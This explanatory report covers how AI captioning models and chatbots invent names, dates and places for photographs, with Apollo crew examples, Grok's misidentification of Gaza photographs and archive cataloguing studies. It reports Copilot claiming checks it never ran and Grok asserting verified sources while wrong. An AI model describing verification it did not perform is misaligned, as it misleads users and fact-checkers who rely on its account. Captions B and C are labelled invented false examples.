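# Factual errors in generated image captions: how captioning models invent people, dates and places

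## What can a photograph show, and what must a caption get from elsewhere?

A captioning model takes an image and writes text about it. Most captioning models today are vision-language models, AI systems that accept both images and text. They can draft catalogue entries for an archive, answer users who ask what an uploaded picture shows, or write alt text, the short description of a web image that screen readers read aloud to blind users.

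A generated caption usually reads well, but it can describe the scene correctly and still name the wrong astronaut or give the wrong year. Captions for historical photographs are especially prone to these errors. Much of the value of these photographs lies in who is in them and when they were taken, and the image often contains little of that information.

### How a captioning model works

Most current vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). The encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder first cuts the picture into square patches, for example of 16 by 16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch of that size holds 768 numbers, which the encoder multiplies by a learned matrix to get one vector. A picture of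 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of these vectors.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then updates each vector using information from all the others, so the vector for a patch of white cloth can also carry information about the helmet above it. Vo calls the resulting vectors visual tokens. The projector converts them into the form the language model uses for words.

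The language model writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the visual tokens, the user's instruction and the text so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the caption, the probability of the whole caption is a product (leaving out the instruction):

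p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = p(t₁ | v) × p(t₂ | t₁, v) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that takes in image and text as a single stream, but training scores the model only on the text tokens it predicts.

This procedure has no separate step for facts, so the model produces "spacesuit" and "Conrad" by the same calculation, although the pixels largely determine the first word and may do very little to determine the second. When the pixels don't determine a name, the model still has to pick a next token, which may be a vague word such as "astronaut" or a name that its training has made likely. The finished sentence doesn't indicate which words are based on the image.

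### Captions, descriptions and the claims in them

AI researchers tend to use "caption" for any text that a model writes about an image. In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) argue that this hides a difference of purpose. A description replaces an image, typically for someone who cannot see it, while a caption adds information to an image that the reader can see. In one of their examples, a photograph of bananas on Wikipedia has a description that mentions several bunches in a grocery store and a caption that explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety.

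Captions and descriptions also differ in vocabulary. Kreiss and colleagues collected 96,918 Wikipedia images that had both, and found significantly more proper nouns in the captions and more adjectives in the descriptions. They also cite earlier work on news photographs, in which proper nouns made up about 20% of New York Times captions and were absent from MS-COCO, a standard research dataset of descriptions. The MS-COCO writers saw each picture without context, so they had no names to include.

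However, a text's purpose alone does not determine what evidence it needs. Kreiss and colleagues cite research with blind and low-vision readers suggesting that a description of politicians in a news article should name them. Sorting individual claims is therefore more useful than sorting whole texts. A visible claim, such as "three men stand by a rocket", is one a person can check by looking at the image. A contextual claim concerns who, which, where or when, and usually needs evidence from outside the image.

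*Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction. It contrasts "this is a person in a suit" with a text that introduces the same person as a team's new general manager, and warns of "context hallucinations" in the second kind. Annotators labelled 10,000 image-text pairs, half with texts by human writers and half with texts by captioning models from 2019. One label, Meta, covers when, where and how someone made the picture. It applied to 25% of the human texts and 59% of the machine-written ones. Some of these details are visible in the picture, such as whether it is a "close-up". But mentions of place were also more common in the machine texts. Multiplying the published shares gives roughly 24% of all machine texts, compared with 7% of all human texts. Many of these mentions were probably vague, because even "in the city" counted as a place. *CORDIAL* (2025) tests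 newer models on the same labels.

### One photograph and three captions

On 14 November 1969 a photographer caught the crew of Apollo 12, the second American mission to land on the Moon, on their way to the rocket. The archive entry, NASA's *APOLLO XII*, lists the picture as S69-58881. On a web page for the same picture, NASA's *Apollo 12 Crew On the Way to Launch*, the alt text reads "Three astronauts in spacesuits wave as they walk toward launchpad". The official caption on that page, caption A from here on, contains far more:

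| Claim in caption A | Kind | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| There are three crew members in the picture | Visible (the number) | The picture |
| They are leaving a building | Visible | The picture |
| One of them is in the lead | Visible | The picture |
| They are the Apollo 12 crew | Contextual | Mission records, or a legible patch |
| The leader is Charles Conrad Jr. | Contextual | Records, or his face |
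| The others are Richard F. Gordon Jr. and Alan L. Bean | Contextual | Records, or their faces |
| Conrad is commander, Gordon command module pilot, Bean lunar module pilot | Contextual | The crew list |
| The building is the Manned Spacecraft Operations Building at Kennedy Space Center | Contextual | Records, or knowledge of the site |
| The launch countdown is under way | Contextual | The launch log |
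| A van took them to Pad A of Launch Complex 39, where their spacecraft stood | Contextual | The launch log |
| Liftoff came at 11:22 a.m. EST on 14 November 1969 | Contextual | The launch log |
| This was the second US lunar landing mission | Contextual | The history of the programme |

Only three of the twelve claims are visible in the photograph. The van ride and the liftoff happened after it was taken, so no picture of this moment could show them. Even the alt text goes a little beyond the image. The men were walking to a van, and the writer added "toward launchpad" from outside knowledge.

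The three visible claims would also fit other photographs. NASA's *APOLLO VIII* shows Frank Borman waving as he leads his crew out of the same building on 21 December 1968. Another photograph that NASA keeps online shows the Apollo 9 crew at the transfer van in March 1969. Photograph S69-35315 shows the Apollo 10 crew making the same walk on 18 May 1969, and NASA's caption for it has almost the same wording as caption A, with different names, pad and date.

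That near-match makes a convincing false caption easy to write. Of the three texts below, A condenses NASA's caption, and B and C are invented examples.

- Caption A (official, condensed): The Apollo 12 crew leaves the Manned Spacecraft Operations Building at Kennedy Space Center. Commander Charles Conrad Jr. leads Richard F. Gordon Jr. and Alan L. Bean to the van for Pad A, where the Apollo 12 spacecraft is waiting. Liftoff: 11:22 a.m. EST, 14 November 1969.
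- Caption B (constructed): The Apollo 10 crew leaves the Manned Spacecraft Operations Building at Kennedy Space Center. John W. Young leads commander Thomas P. Stafford and Eugene A. Cernan to the van for Pad B, where the Apollo 10 spacecraft is waiting. Liftoff: 12:49 p.m. EDT, 18 May 1969.
- Caption C (constructed): The Apollo 12 crew leaves the Manned Spacecraft Operations Building at Kennedy Space Center. Commander Thomas P. Stafford leads John W. Young and Eugene A. Cernan to the van for Pad A, where the Apollo 12 spacecraft is waiting. Liftoff: 11:22 a.m. EST, 14 November 1969.

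Caption B is internally consistent. The crew, pad and launch time match the official record of Apollo 10, as in NASA's *Astronaut John Young During Final Suiting Operations for Apollo 10 Mission* (2018), and an editor could print the text unchanged under S69-35315. Under S69-58881, it names the wrong men, mission, pad and date. A launch caption on Google Arts & Culture lists the Apollo 10 hardware as Spacecraft 106, Lunar Module 4 and Saturn 505. Adding those numbers would make caption B more persuasive without correcting any of its errors about S69-58881.

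Even a caption that named the right mission could misidentify the men. In another photograph of the Apollo 10 walkout, on a NASA history page, Stafford is in front and Young is behind him, so a caption that is correct for one photograph can be wrong for another.

Caption C has a different kind of error, one in the text itself. Stafford, Young and Cernan flew Apollo 10, not Apollo 12, which anyone can check against a crew list. A text-only checker (a language model that judges a caption without access to the image) therefore has grounds to reject C but not B.

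### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers call errors like these hallucinations, but they disagree on what the term covers. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace much of the disagreement to the choice of reference. They say an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference the evaluator treats as true, such as a source document, an image or the world at large. A claim can also be judged unknown rather than false.

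In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked factual claims that nobody could verify from the image, even if they were true, but left hedged wording such as "it looks like" alone. This rule is sensible for testing whether a model describes what the image shows. It would be far too harsh for captions, because if a model wrote caption A word for word, most of the text would count as hallucination.

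*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) separates faithfulness hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the image, from factuality hallucinations, which contradict world knowledge. Caption C is clearly a factuality hallucination. Caption B is harder to classify because it contradicts no known fact about the world, and it is inconsistent with the image only if someone can tell from the image alone that the people shown are not Stafford, Young and Cernan.

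For captions of historical photographs, a workable definition of hallucination is generated content that is stated as if it were supported by the model's input and the facts, including the archive's records, but is not. Lucky guesses are hard to classify under this definition. If a model writes "Conrad" without real evidence and happens to be right, the caption is true, but a reader without the records can't tell it from a wrong guess.

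### Where the picture can settle a contextual claim

Visible and contextual claims differ by degree. The caption "a beach in Thailand" is more specific than a photograph of a generic beach allows, because nothing in the picture identifies the country. The caption "a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is visible in the background.

Writing in the picture works the same way. A street sign can identify a location, a tail number an aircraft, a name tag a person and a mission patch an Apollo crew. According to NASA's *Official insignia of Apollo 12*, that mission's emblem has the words Apollo XII, Conrad, Gordon and Bean along its edge. If a patch of that design is legible on a suit in S69-58881, it is strong evidence for caption A and against B and C.

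Whether text in a photograph is legible depends on the copy the model receives as well as on the original. An emblem 16 pixels wide in that copy would fill a single patch of the encoder's grid, and its lettering would be lost before encoding. Models can also misread text, and Mickus and colleagues label those errors separately.

Faces are a harder case because a model can sometimes recognise them. Entity recognition means naming the particular person, object, place or event in an image, not only its kind. Someone who has seen many portraits of Conrad can pick him out, and a model trained on many labelled pictures of him might do so too. The name then rests on real evidence from the pixels and memory together. But a correct name looks the same whether the model recognised the face or guessed from the suit and the setting. Recognising the men also doesn't establish when the picture was taken.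 A picture in NASA's *50 Years Ago* shows the same three men posing in front of their Saturn V rocket on 8 September 1969, two months before the launch.

Some claims that seem checkable by looking at a photograph also need context. In the image text for one crew portrait in NASA's *Portraits*, Conrad, Gordon and Bean pose in front of "the lunar module". NASA's *Apollo 12 Crew Portrait* appears to show the same photograph, but its alt text reads "lunar lander mockup". A good mock-up resembles the real vehicle, so a viewer may need to know where the photograph was taken to tell which one it shows.

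Official records also need some care. Another of NASA's portraits of the Apollo 12 crew shows Conrad beside a mock-up. Its caption is dated 22 September 1969, but the record on the same page lists the picture as taken on 3 July. The later date may be when the portrait was released. The photograph offers no obvious way to decide between the dates, and a model that copied either one would be repeating it without checking it.

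## What happens when chatbots identify news photographs?

People often ask chatbots where a news photograph comes from, which is a request for contextual claims. Chatbots answer using the same kind of vision-language model that writes captions, often with a web search. Agency photographs are useful for checking these answers because the agency usually records who took the picture, where and when.

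### A photograph from Gaza City

On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photographer for the French news agency AFP, photographed a severely underweight girl in her mother's arms. AFP's caption, which Getty Images (2025) reproduces, gives her name as Mariam Dawwas, her age as nine and the place as the Rimal neighbourhood of Gaza City.

Users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where a picture of a starving girl came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old Yemeni girl, in October 2018. The name, age, country and date were all wrong. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) reported for AFP in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that when users challenged the answer, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It eventually acknowledged the error, but when asked again the next day, it still said the picture was from Yemen.

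A chatbot can repeat an error after a user corrects it because the correction only becomes part of the text that the model continues in that conversation. It doesn't change the model, so another user's question starts without the correction. Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in technology ethics, told AFP that explaining the mistake changes neither the training data nor the "alignment", the fine-tuning that shapes which answers a model favours. A chatbot with web search might find a published correction, but it isn't guaranteed to.

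Grok's false answer spread widely online. It led people to accuse Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French lawmaker who had posted the photograph with a true caption, of spreading disinformation about the war between Israel and Hamas.

AFP then showed the same photograph to Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral AI, and it also placed the scene in Yemen. Mistral trains Le Chat partly on AFP articles, under an agreement with the agency. That training almost certainly couldn't have helped, because the photograph was only a few days old.

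Diesbach suggested a chatbot might properly answer that the picture could come from Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with a famine. Someone who doesn't recognise the girl can infer little more from the image alone.

### Iraq 2014 and Yemen 2016

Grok had made similar errors in the preceding days. In one case, it said a photograph of a girl pleading for food in a crowd showed a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority, fleeing the Islamic State group near Mount Sinjar in Iraq on 10 August 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture to the Associated Press (AP), whose photographer Abdel Kareem Hana took it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Another AP picture shows the same girl from a different angle.

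*Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025), written for the Australian news agency AAP, collects more of Grok's answers about this picture. One gave the date as 11 August and credited the Reuters photographer Rodi Said. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features, but Dirga found no picture of his that matched. Another Reuters photographer took a picture of a Yazidi girl from Sinjar who looks vaguely like the girl in Gaza. The false answer combined a real photographer with a real event, much as caption B in the Apollo example combines real facts about the wrong mission.

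On 28 July Grok gave the correct photographer, date and city. About 30 hours later it was again describing the girl as a Yazidi in Iraq.

The other error came after the US senator Bernie Sanders posted two pictures of a malnourished child. A user asked what year they were from, and Grok answered that they were taken in 2016 in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced them to Jehad Alshrafi, who took them for AP on 23 July 2025 in the Shati refugee camp in Gaza City. The child was two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful.

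Human fact-checkers did not agree on every detail either. The European Broadcasting Union's *Fact-Check Dispatch* quotes a Belgian team that found the same boy, camp and day but credited a different photographer, al-Qattaa of AFP. Both men may have photographed the boy. Orsini and Mahieddine mention a July picture by al-Qattaa of a starving child in Gaza that Grok also placed in Yemen in 2016. Internet users accused Libération, the newspaper that had published the picture, of manipulation.

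The cause of Grok's errors is uncertain. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed Dirga to Grok's system prompt, which contains its developer's standing instructions. The developer instructed Grok to assume, for controversial questions, that viewpoints from the media are biased. That may have contributed, but it can't explain why Le Chat, another company's chatbot, made the same mistake about Mariam Dawwas.

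### Seven chatbots and ten agency photographs

Viral errors don't show how often chatbots get such questions wrong. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a more systematic test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The center tested seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5).

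The researchers used ten pictures of news events that often attract misinformation, all taken by photojournalists from prominent agencies. They asked each chatbot whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. A fact-checker could find these details fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online.

An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) were correct. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers correct. If each of the seven chatbots received 40 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers and the other six gave about three between them.

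The standard is demanding, because the chance of a fully correct answer is a product:

p(all correct) = p(place) × p(date | place) × p(photographer | place, date)

Here each term after the first is the chance of getting that fact right when the earlier ones are right. In an invented example, a chatbot names the right place 60% of the time, the right date in half of those cases, and the right photographer in a third of the cases where both are right. Only 10% of its answers would be fully correct, so a score of 5% is compatible with many partly correct answers. The chatbots were best at locations, then dates, then photographers. An archive might not mind a missing photographer in a draft caption, but a wrong date would matter more.

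GPT-5 may have done better partly because it sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search. The other chatbots appeared to generate a description of the picture and then search for those words. That kind of search can return a different picture of a similar scene, as happened with a photograph of a damaged kitchen.

### How one wrong clue spreads

One of the ten pictures shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity picked out a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European architecture and muddy brown water. It used these clues to search for the flood and its date, then found the photographer, Alberto Saiz of AP, through further searches. This was the only one of the ten pictures that Perplexity got completely right.

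Grok's Deep Research mode, which spends longer searching, used many of the same clues. But it gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach" and narrowed the search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. Because the other clues, including the number plate and the buildings, correctly pointed to Europe, it settled on floods in Venice, Italy. The sound evidence for Europe made this wrong answer look better supported.

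An error like this also affects the rest of the answer. A chatbot that misidentifies the location as Venice will search for the dates of Venetian floods and for photographers who covered them. CJR reports that, across the test, chatbots that got the location wrong often got the date and photographer wrong too.

Unlike a mission patch, a Venice Beach shirt is weak evidence, because people wear such shirts anywhere. Other writing in the test pictures was more useful. Most of the chatbots read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact location.

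The chatbots made a different mistake with a picture of Pope Leo XIV taken in the Vatican in May 2025, the month of his election. Most recognised the Vatican, but most also named a previous pope, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, and then gave a date and photographer to match. CJR tentatively suggests that "Francis" was the statistically likely answer because far more pictures of earlier popes are available. Timing may also have mattered, since a model whose training ended before the election could not have learned from any picture of Leo as pope.

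Copilot produced the most elaborate false answer. Shown a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar, it concluded that John Smith took the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow on 23 June 2025. Its report listed metadata from the image file, reverse searches on three engines, an analysis with a shadow-measuring tool and a check of US copyright records. Copilot had not run the checks, and the file was a screenshot with no camera metadata.

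A chatbot generates its explanation of how it identified a photograph the same way it generates a name or a date, so the explanation is weak evidence that it checked anything. A link to a page with the same photograph is better evidence because a reader can open it.

All ten photographs were authentic, but every chatbot labelled at least one as AI-generated. ChatGPT with o4-mini-high mislabelled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. Some pictures received different labels as a downloaded copy and as a screenshot.

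Chatbots gave more answers in Deep Research and similar modes, which use more computing, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without these modes, they more often declined to answer or expressed uncertainty.

### What ten photographs can and cannot show

Ten photographs are a small sample. The 280 answers are also not independent, because about 28 concern each picture, so one unusually hard picture could shift the total noticeably. The pictures were widely published, and copies were available online. The results therefore suggest that the chatbots searched poorly, but they are weaker evidence of how chatbots handle a photograph that exists only in one archive. Companies have also replaced the models since 2025.

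Larger studies support the finding that dates are harder to identify than places. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on photographs from the New York Times, without web search. The models gave the exact date for between 0.8% and 3.2% of the pictures and the exact location for between 16% and 32.5%. When the researchers supplied three news articles that their system had selected as relevant, the ranges rose to 3.2–4.8% for dates and 33.3–35.5% for locations.

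*M4FC* (2025), which uses images from real fact-checks, also reports that dates are harder to predict than locations. Part of the gap exists because an exact day is a narrower target than a city, but some captions still need the exact day.

Chatbots seem to do better when asked only where a photograph was taken. CJR cites an investigation by Bellingcat, which works with publicly available material, in which three ChatGPT models located pictures better than Google Lens did. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes a later round in which a newer model, GPT-5 Pro, did no better than o4-mini-high on five of the hardest pictures. For a photograph of the Dutch beach resort of Noordwijk, most older models named the right country but the wrong town. Many relied on the Ferris wheel and chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort.

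### Full Fact's tests in 2026

In February 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began questioning chatbots as part of its daily work. Just before publishing an article about a false claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim. They put it to three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5, then asked again after the article appeared.

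Full Fact's results, published in August, list 39 major errors from the first five months. Thirty-three occurred before the relevant article was published and six after. Several entries cover more than one model, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so an error rate can't be calculated from the results.

About 27 of the 33 earlier errors concern pictures or video. In more than half of these, a chatbot accepted fake or staged material as real, such as an AI-generated view of Earth from NASA's Artemis II mission. In about ten, it assigned the wrong place, date or event to real material, as Grok had done with the pictures from Gaza. For example, Grok answered that a photograph of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people trying to leave Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at the Burning Man festival in Nevada in September 2023.

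In an error much like the confusion between Apollo crews, all three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 for the march of the same name in May 2026. For footage of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT gave a street in Tel Aviv, an Israeli news outlet and a date in October 2024, none of which had anything to do with the fire.

Some answers improved after Full Fact published its article. For example, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window now gave a corrected answer. However, five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones. Chatbots sometimes cited Full Fact's articles in their corrected answers, so at least part of the improvement came from human fact-checking. An obscure archive photograph is unlikely to have been fact-checked.

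OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used its developer interface, not the consumer version of ChatGPT, and that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model did not receive the image through the link, its answer came from the surrounding text or from a search, so the error is weak evidence of how well it interprets pictures.

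Google called the Gemini models out of date and found that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran this check after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact-checks were probably already online, so the check doesn't show how the website would have answered on the day a claim first spread.

### Newer models

In September 2026, chatbots still disagreed about whether a photograph was authentic. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly said an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient. One picture can't establish which chatbot is generally more reliable.

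The closest systematic follow-up to the Tow Center's test is *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which gave models 1,527 images and asked whether the situation in each had factual support. The models received no captions, only a general instruction to verify each image. *EviScene* also tested some models as agents that could search the web, look for matching images and read pages.

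Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on supported and refuted images, so random guessing gives 50%. A second score counts an answer only if the verdict is right and the explanation gives sufficient grounds for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, image only | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Right and well grounded, image only | Right and well grounded, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
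| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | Not tested | 6.8% | Not tested |

Without tools, the best models reached the right verdict in about three cases in four but gave sufficient grounds for it in fewer than one in ten. Search tools improved the grounds far more than the verdicts. Even so, the best agent, a small model that Wang and colleagues trained for this task, gave a correct and well-grounded answer in 52.3% of cases. The researchers blocked fact-checking websites so the agents could not repeat a published verdict, as some chatbots may have done in Full Fact's later rounds.

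Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy is low mostly because it rejects images too often. Without tools, it caught 96.5% of the refuted images but also rejected about 71% of the supported ones. The Tow Center had seen a milder form of this error when chatbots labelled real news photographs as AI-generated.

These scores aren't directly comparable to the Tow Center's 5%. Wang and colleagues asked for a verdict of supported or refuted, and did not require a date or a photographer. Their collection also contains many AI-generated images, including some that count as supported because they depict real events. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, including its own.

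## How accurate are generated descriptions of archive photographs?

Archive photographs often have no copy online, but many prints have writing on the back or on the mount, such as a date stamp, a photographer's name or a typed label. In most tests of generated catalogue descriptions, the model received this writing, or existing catalogue data, together with the image. When the model gets a date wrong in these tests, it has often misread the evidence it was given. The results would probably be worse for a print with nothing written on it.

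The studies also use different definitions of an error. Only one of the studies below counted wrong dates and photographers' names separately from mistakes about the scene. All the models tested are at least a year old, and newer ones may read handwriting better.

### One hundred photographs of Plum Island

Northeastern University holds more than 75,000 undescribed photographs from the Boston Globe's library. In *ViSTA Testing*, Facklam (2025) checked how well Google's Gemini could describe 100 of them, all from folders about Plum Island, Massachusetts. Gemini received the front and back of each print and had to write a title and an abstract (a short description), name the photographer, give the date and transcribe the writing on the back.

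Facklam graded 87 of the titles and 72 of the abstracts fully accurate. Another 22 titles and abstracts had small mistakes, and 19 had a mistake that changed what the photograph was about. Misread writing affected 17 of the 19 with serious mistakes but only 8 of the 22 with small ones.

The minor mistakes were mostly about things visible in the photograph. Gemini might count 12 birds where there were 18, call a truck a snowplough or describe a slightly worn dinghy as derelict. Mistakes about visible things could also be serious, such as a title that described a dog on the beach as a child. But most of the serious errors were wrong names, partly because Facklam classed a wrong place name as a serious error.

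Gemini misread "Plum Island" as "Thurni Island" in one record and as "Churn Island" in another. Both records describe a man named John Simmons, whose name is followed by the abbreviation ENCM. Gemini said this was "likely" "Engineer in Charge of Maintenance" in one record and expanded it without hedging as "Engineering Construction Mechanic" in the other, so at least one expansion is wrong.

Dates were a bigger problem than titles. Ninety-nine of the photographs had a date on the back. Gemini gave a date for 73 of them, and 64 of those dates were correct, which is 88% (Facklam's report gives 85%). So only about two-thirds of the 99 photographs were dated correctly. Three of the nine wrong dates were off by more than a year, and one of those by more than five years. Wrong dates are harder for a cataloguer to spot than missing ones because they look like the correct dates around them.

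Ninety-four photographs had a photographer's name on the back, and Gemini missed 15 of these names. Of the names it gave, nine had a slight misspelling or lacked an initial, and three belonged to someone else or were invented. Facklam counts 73 exact matches, but 12 errors among 79 names would leave only 67. The library uses these names and dates to work out who owns the copyright, as well as for searching.

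A careful reviewer can also miss a wrong name. The photograph with the dog has the name Jack Sheahan on the back, but Gemini entered Betsy Colby as the photographer and credited the picture to Ted Dolly in its abstract. Facklam still graded the abstract 100% accurate, presumably because it described the beach correctly.

A hundred photographs of one island, graded mainly by one person, can't represent a whole archive. The place name was the same in every photograph, so a model would have more names to misread in a more varied collection.

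### What readers notice

Facklam could compare each text with the back of the print, but the 139 participants in the *ArchiveGPT* experiment (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) had only the photograph to check it against.

The experiment used 40 cards from the image archive of the Leibniz-Zentrum für Archäologie, an archaeological research institute in Mainz, Germany. Each card holds one or more photographs of an object, building, landscape or person, with a handwritten or typed label that may give details such as where an object was found and which museum keeps it. Experts wrote one catalogue description for each card, and InternVL2, an open vision-language model from 2024, wrote another.

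InternVL2 could read the labels and was told to include only information found in the photograph or the text. It produced three versions for each card. A non-expert then chose the best one, free of typing errors and any mistakes a non-expert could detect. An expert also checked the German translation. The generated descriptions were therefore probably better than a single attempt by the model.

Participants saw each photograph without its label, together with one description at a time. They estimated how accurate and useful each of the 80 descriptions was and judged whether an AI had written it. This last judgment was correct 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

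They also leaned towards answering that an expert had written a text, which can distort a simple percentage. Abele and colleagues therefore calculated d′, a standard measure of how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of generated descriptions that a participant called generated, and the false alarm rate is the share of expert descriptions they called generated. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who only guesses scores 0.

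The average score was 0.67. The 29 participants with a background in archives or archaeology, including students and hobbyists, averaged 0.83, and the other 110 averaged 0.62. This difference was not statistically significant, but the first group was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

On average, participants judged the generated descriptions to be 67.6% accurate and the expert ones 76.1%. These figures are impressions, so they can't serve as error rates. Anyone can see that a photograph shows a bronze hand, but few people could tell without the label whether the hand was found in Bregenz. That may be one reason even the experts' descriptions didn't score higher. Abele and colleagues report that small misreadings and hallucinations remained in the generated texts, but the ratings don't separate claims about what is visible from claims about context.

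The more accurate participants thought a generated description was, the harder they found it to recognise as generated. Abele and colleagues take this as a sign that the better texts resembled expert work. It could also mean that participants trusted a text more when it sounded like an expert's, whether or not its facts were right.

*Seeing History Unseen*, a University of Basel study by Mähr and Twente, gives a clearer example of readers preferring a text with an error. Mähr and Twente asked 21 humanities scholars to rank alt text by four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 VL 8B) for 20 items from a project on the history of Basel. Only four of the items were photographs. The others included maps, charts, drawings and newspaper scans.

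No model did significantly better than the others. The main ranking criteria were qualities of good alt text, such as being concise and mentioning the most important visible features, and did not include accuracy. Mähr and Twente then checked some of the top-ranked texts themselves and found at least one error by every model.

One of these texts describes a 1992 leaflet by a group called Freiräume für Frauen ("free spaces for women"). Fourteen of the 21 scholars ranked Gemini's version first. It includes the group's name and the year, but it describes two people as walking down a staircase when they are walking up it in the picture.

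The contextual claims in this text were correct, but a claim about what the photograph shows was wrong, the opposite of the usual pattern with news photographs. This is probably because Mähr and Twente had supplied each item's title, date and description from the catalogue. The model could copy the group's name and the year from there, but it had to work out the direction of walking from the image.

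Faults in catalogue data can also carry over into the generated descriptions. The top-ranked text for an antisemitic caricature from 1898, generated by Llama, included the phrase "rich Jew" without comment. Mähr and Twente think the phrase probably came from the catalogue data or from biased training data.

Readers outside the archive profession may also prefer generated text. Roke's *Metadata Remediation through Human-AI Collaboration* describes a test at Emory University in Atlanta in which 96 of 118 students and staff preferred generated or partly generated descriptions to the existing human ones. Many of the existing descriptions were very short, and undergraduates in particular valued the extra context, although that is also where readers are least able to notice a mistake.

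### Four similar percentages

Several projects report a figure between 64% and 70%, but each figure measures something different, so together they don't show that generated descriptions are about two-thirds accurate. The projects include *ArchiveGPT* and the Emory test, as well as a study of a community archive by Wise, Fenlon and colleagues, *'Appears to be about'* (2026), and a University of Kansas project, *Enhanced archival metadata through AI* (2026).

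| Study | Model | Figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abele and colleagues | InternVL2 | 67.6% | How accurate participants thought the generated descriptions were |
| Roke | Claude | 68% | How often the metadata met a standard for correct values, terms and spelling |
| Wise and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 69.6% | The average share of catalogue fields that human coders judged accurate |
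| *Enhanced archival metadata through AI* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | How often the subject terms matched a standard vocabulary |

None of these figures separates errors in visible claims from errors in contextual claims.

The Kansas project generated metadata for 2,263 digitised photographs and reports substantial improvements over the minimal earlier descriptions. Its 64% match rate counts terms that correspond to a heading in FAST, a standard list of subject headings, whether or not the heading fits the photograph. If a model placed a street scene in the wrong town, the name of that town could still match.

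Roke's 68% is closer to a measure of accuracy, but the standard also covers spelling and punctuation. Roke attributes most of the failures to transcription errors. In one example, Claude misspelled a performer's name as "Blach Thompson" in the title but spelled it correctly, as "Blanch Thompson", in the description. Roke also found that the model tended to infer personal relationships that the image didn't clearly show.

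According to Roke, hallucinations were rare, and dating was one of the model's strengths. These claims are difficult to test. The Emory collection contains over 12,000 photographs of African American life, assembled by a dealer, and most have no provenance or other information beyond the image itself, so for many there may be no record to check a name or date against. Roke also doesn't give a sample size.

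Wise and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, in informal language, to write catalogue records for 140 items from the archive of 4-H, an American youth organisation. Human coders then compared each record with the item. A typical record had about 14 fields, of which about ten were accurate. Some of the accurate fields were too vague to be much use. For example, ChatGPT gave "4-H Subcommittee" as the creator of a set of minutes that named a more specific author.

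Most of the items were documents, and there is no separate figure for the photographs. Many of the errors Wise and colleagues describe are contextual, though. ChatGPT often took dates from file names, so it could give a historical object the date of its scan. It also assigned items to collections that sounded plausible but did not exist, such as "National 4-H Conference records and publications".

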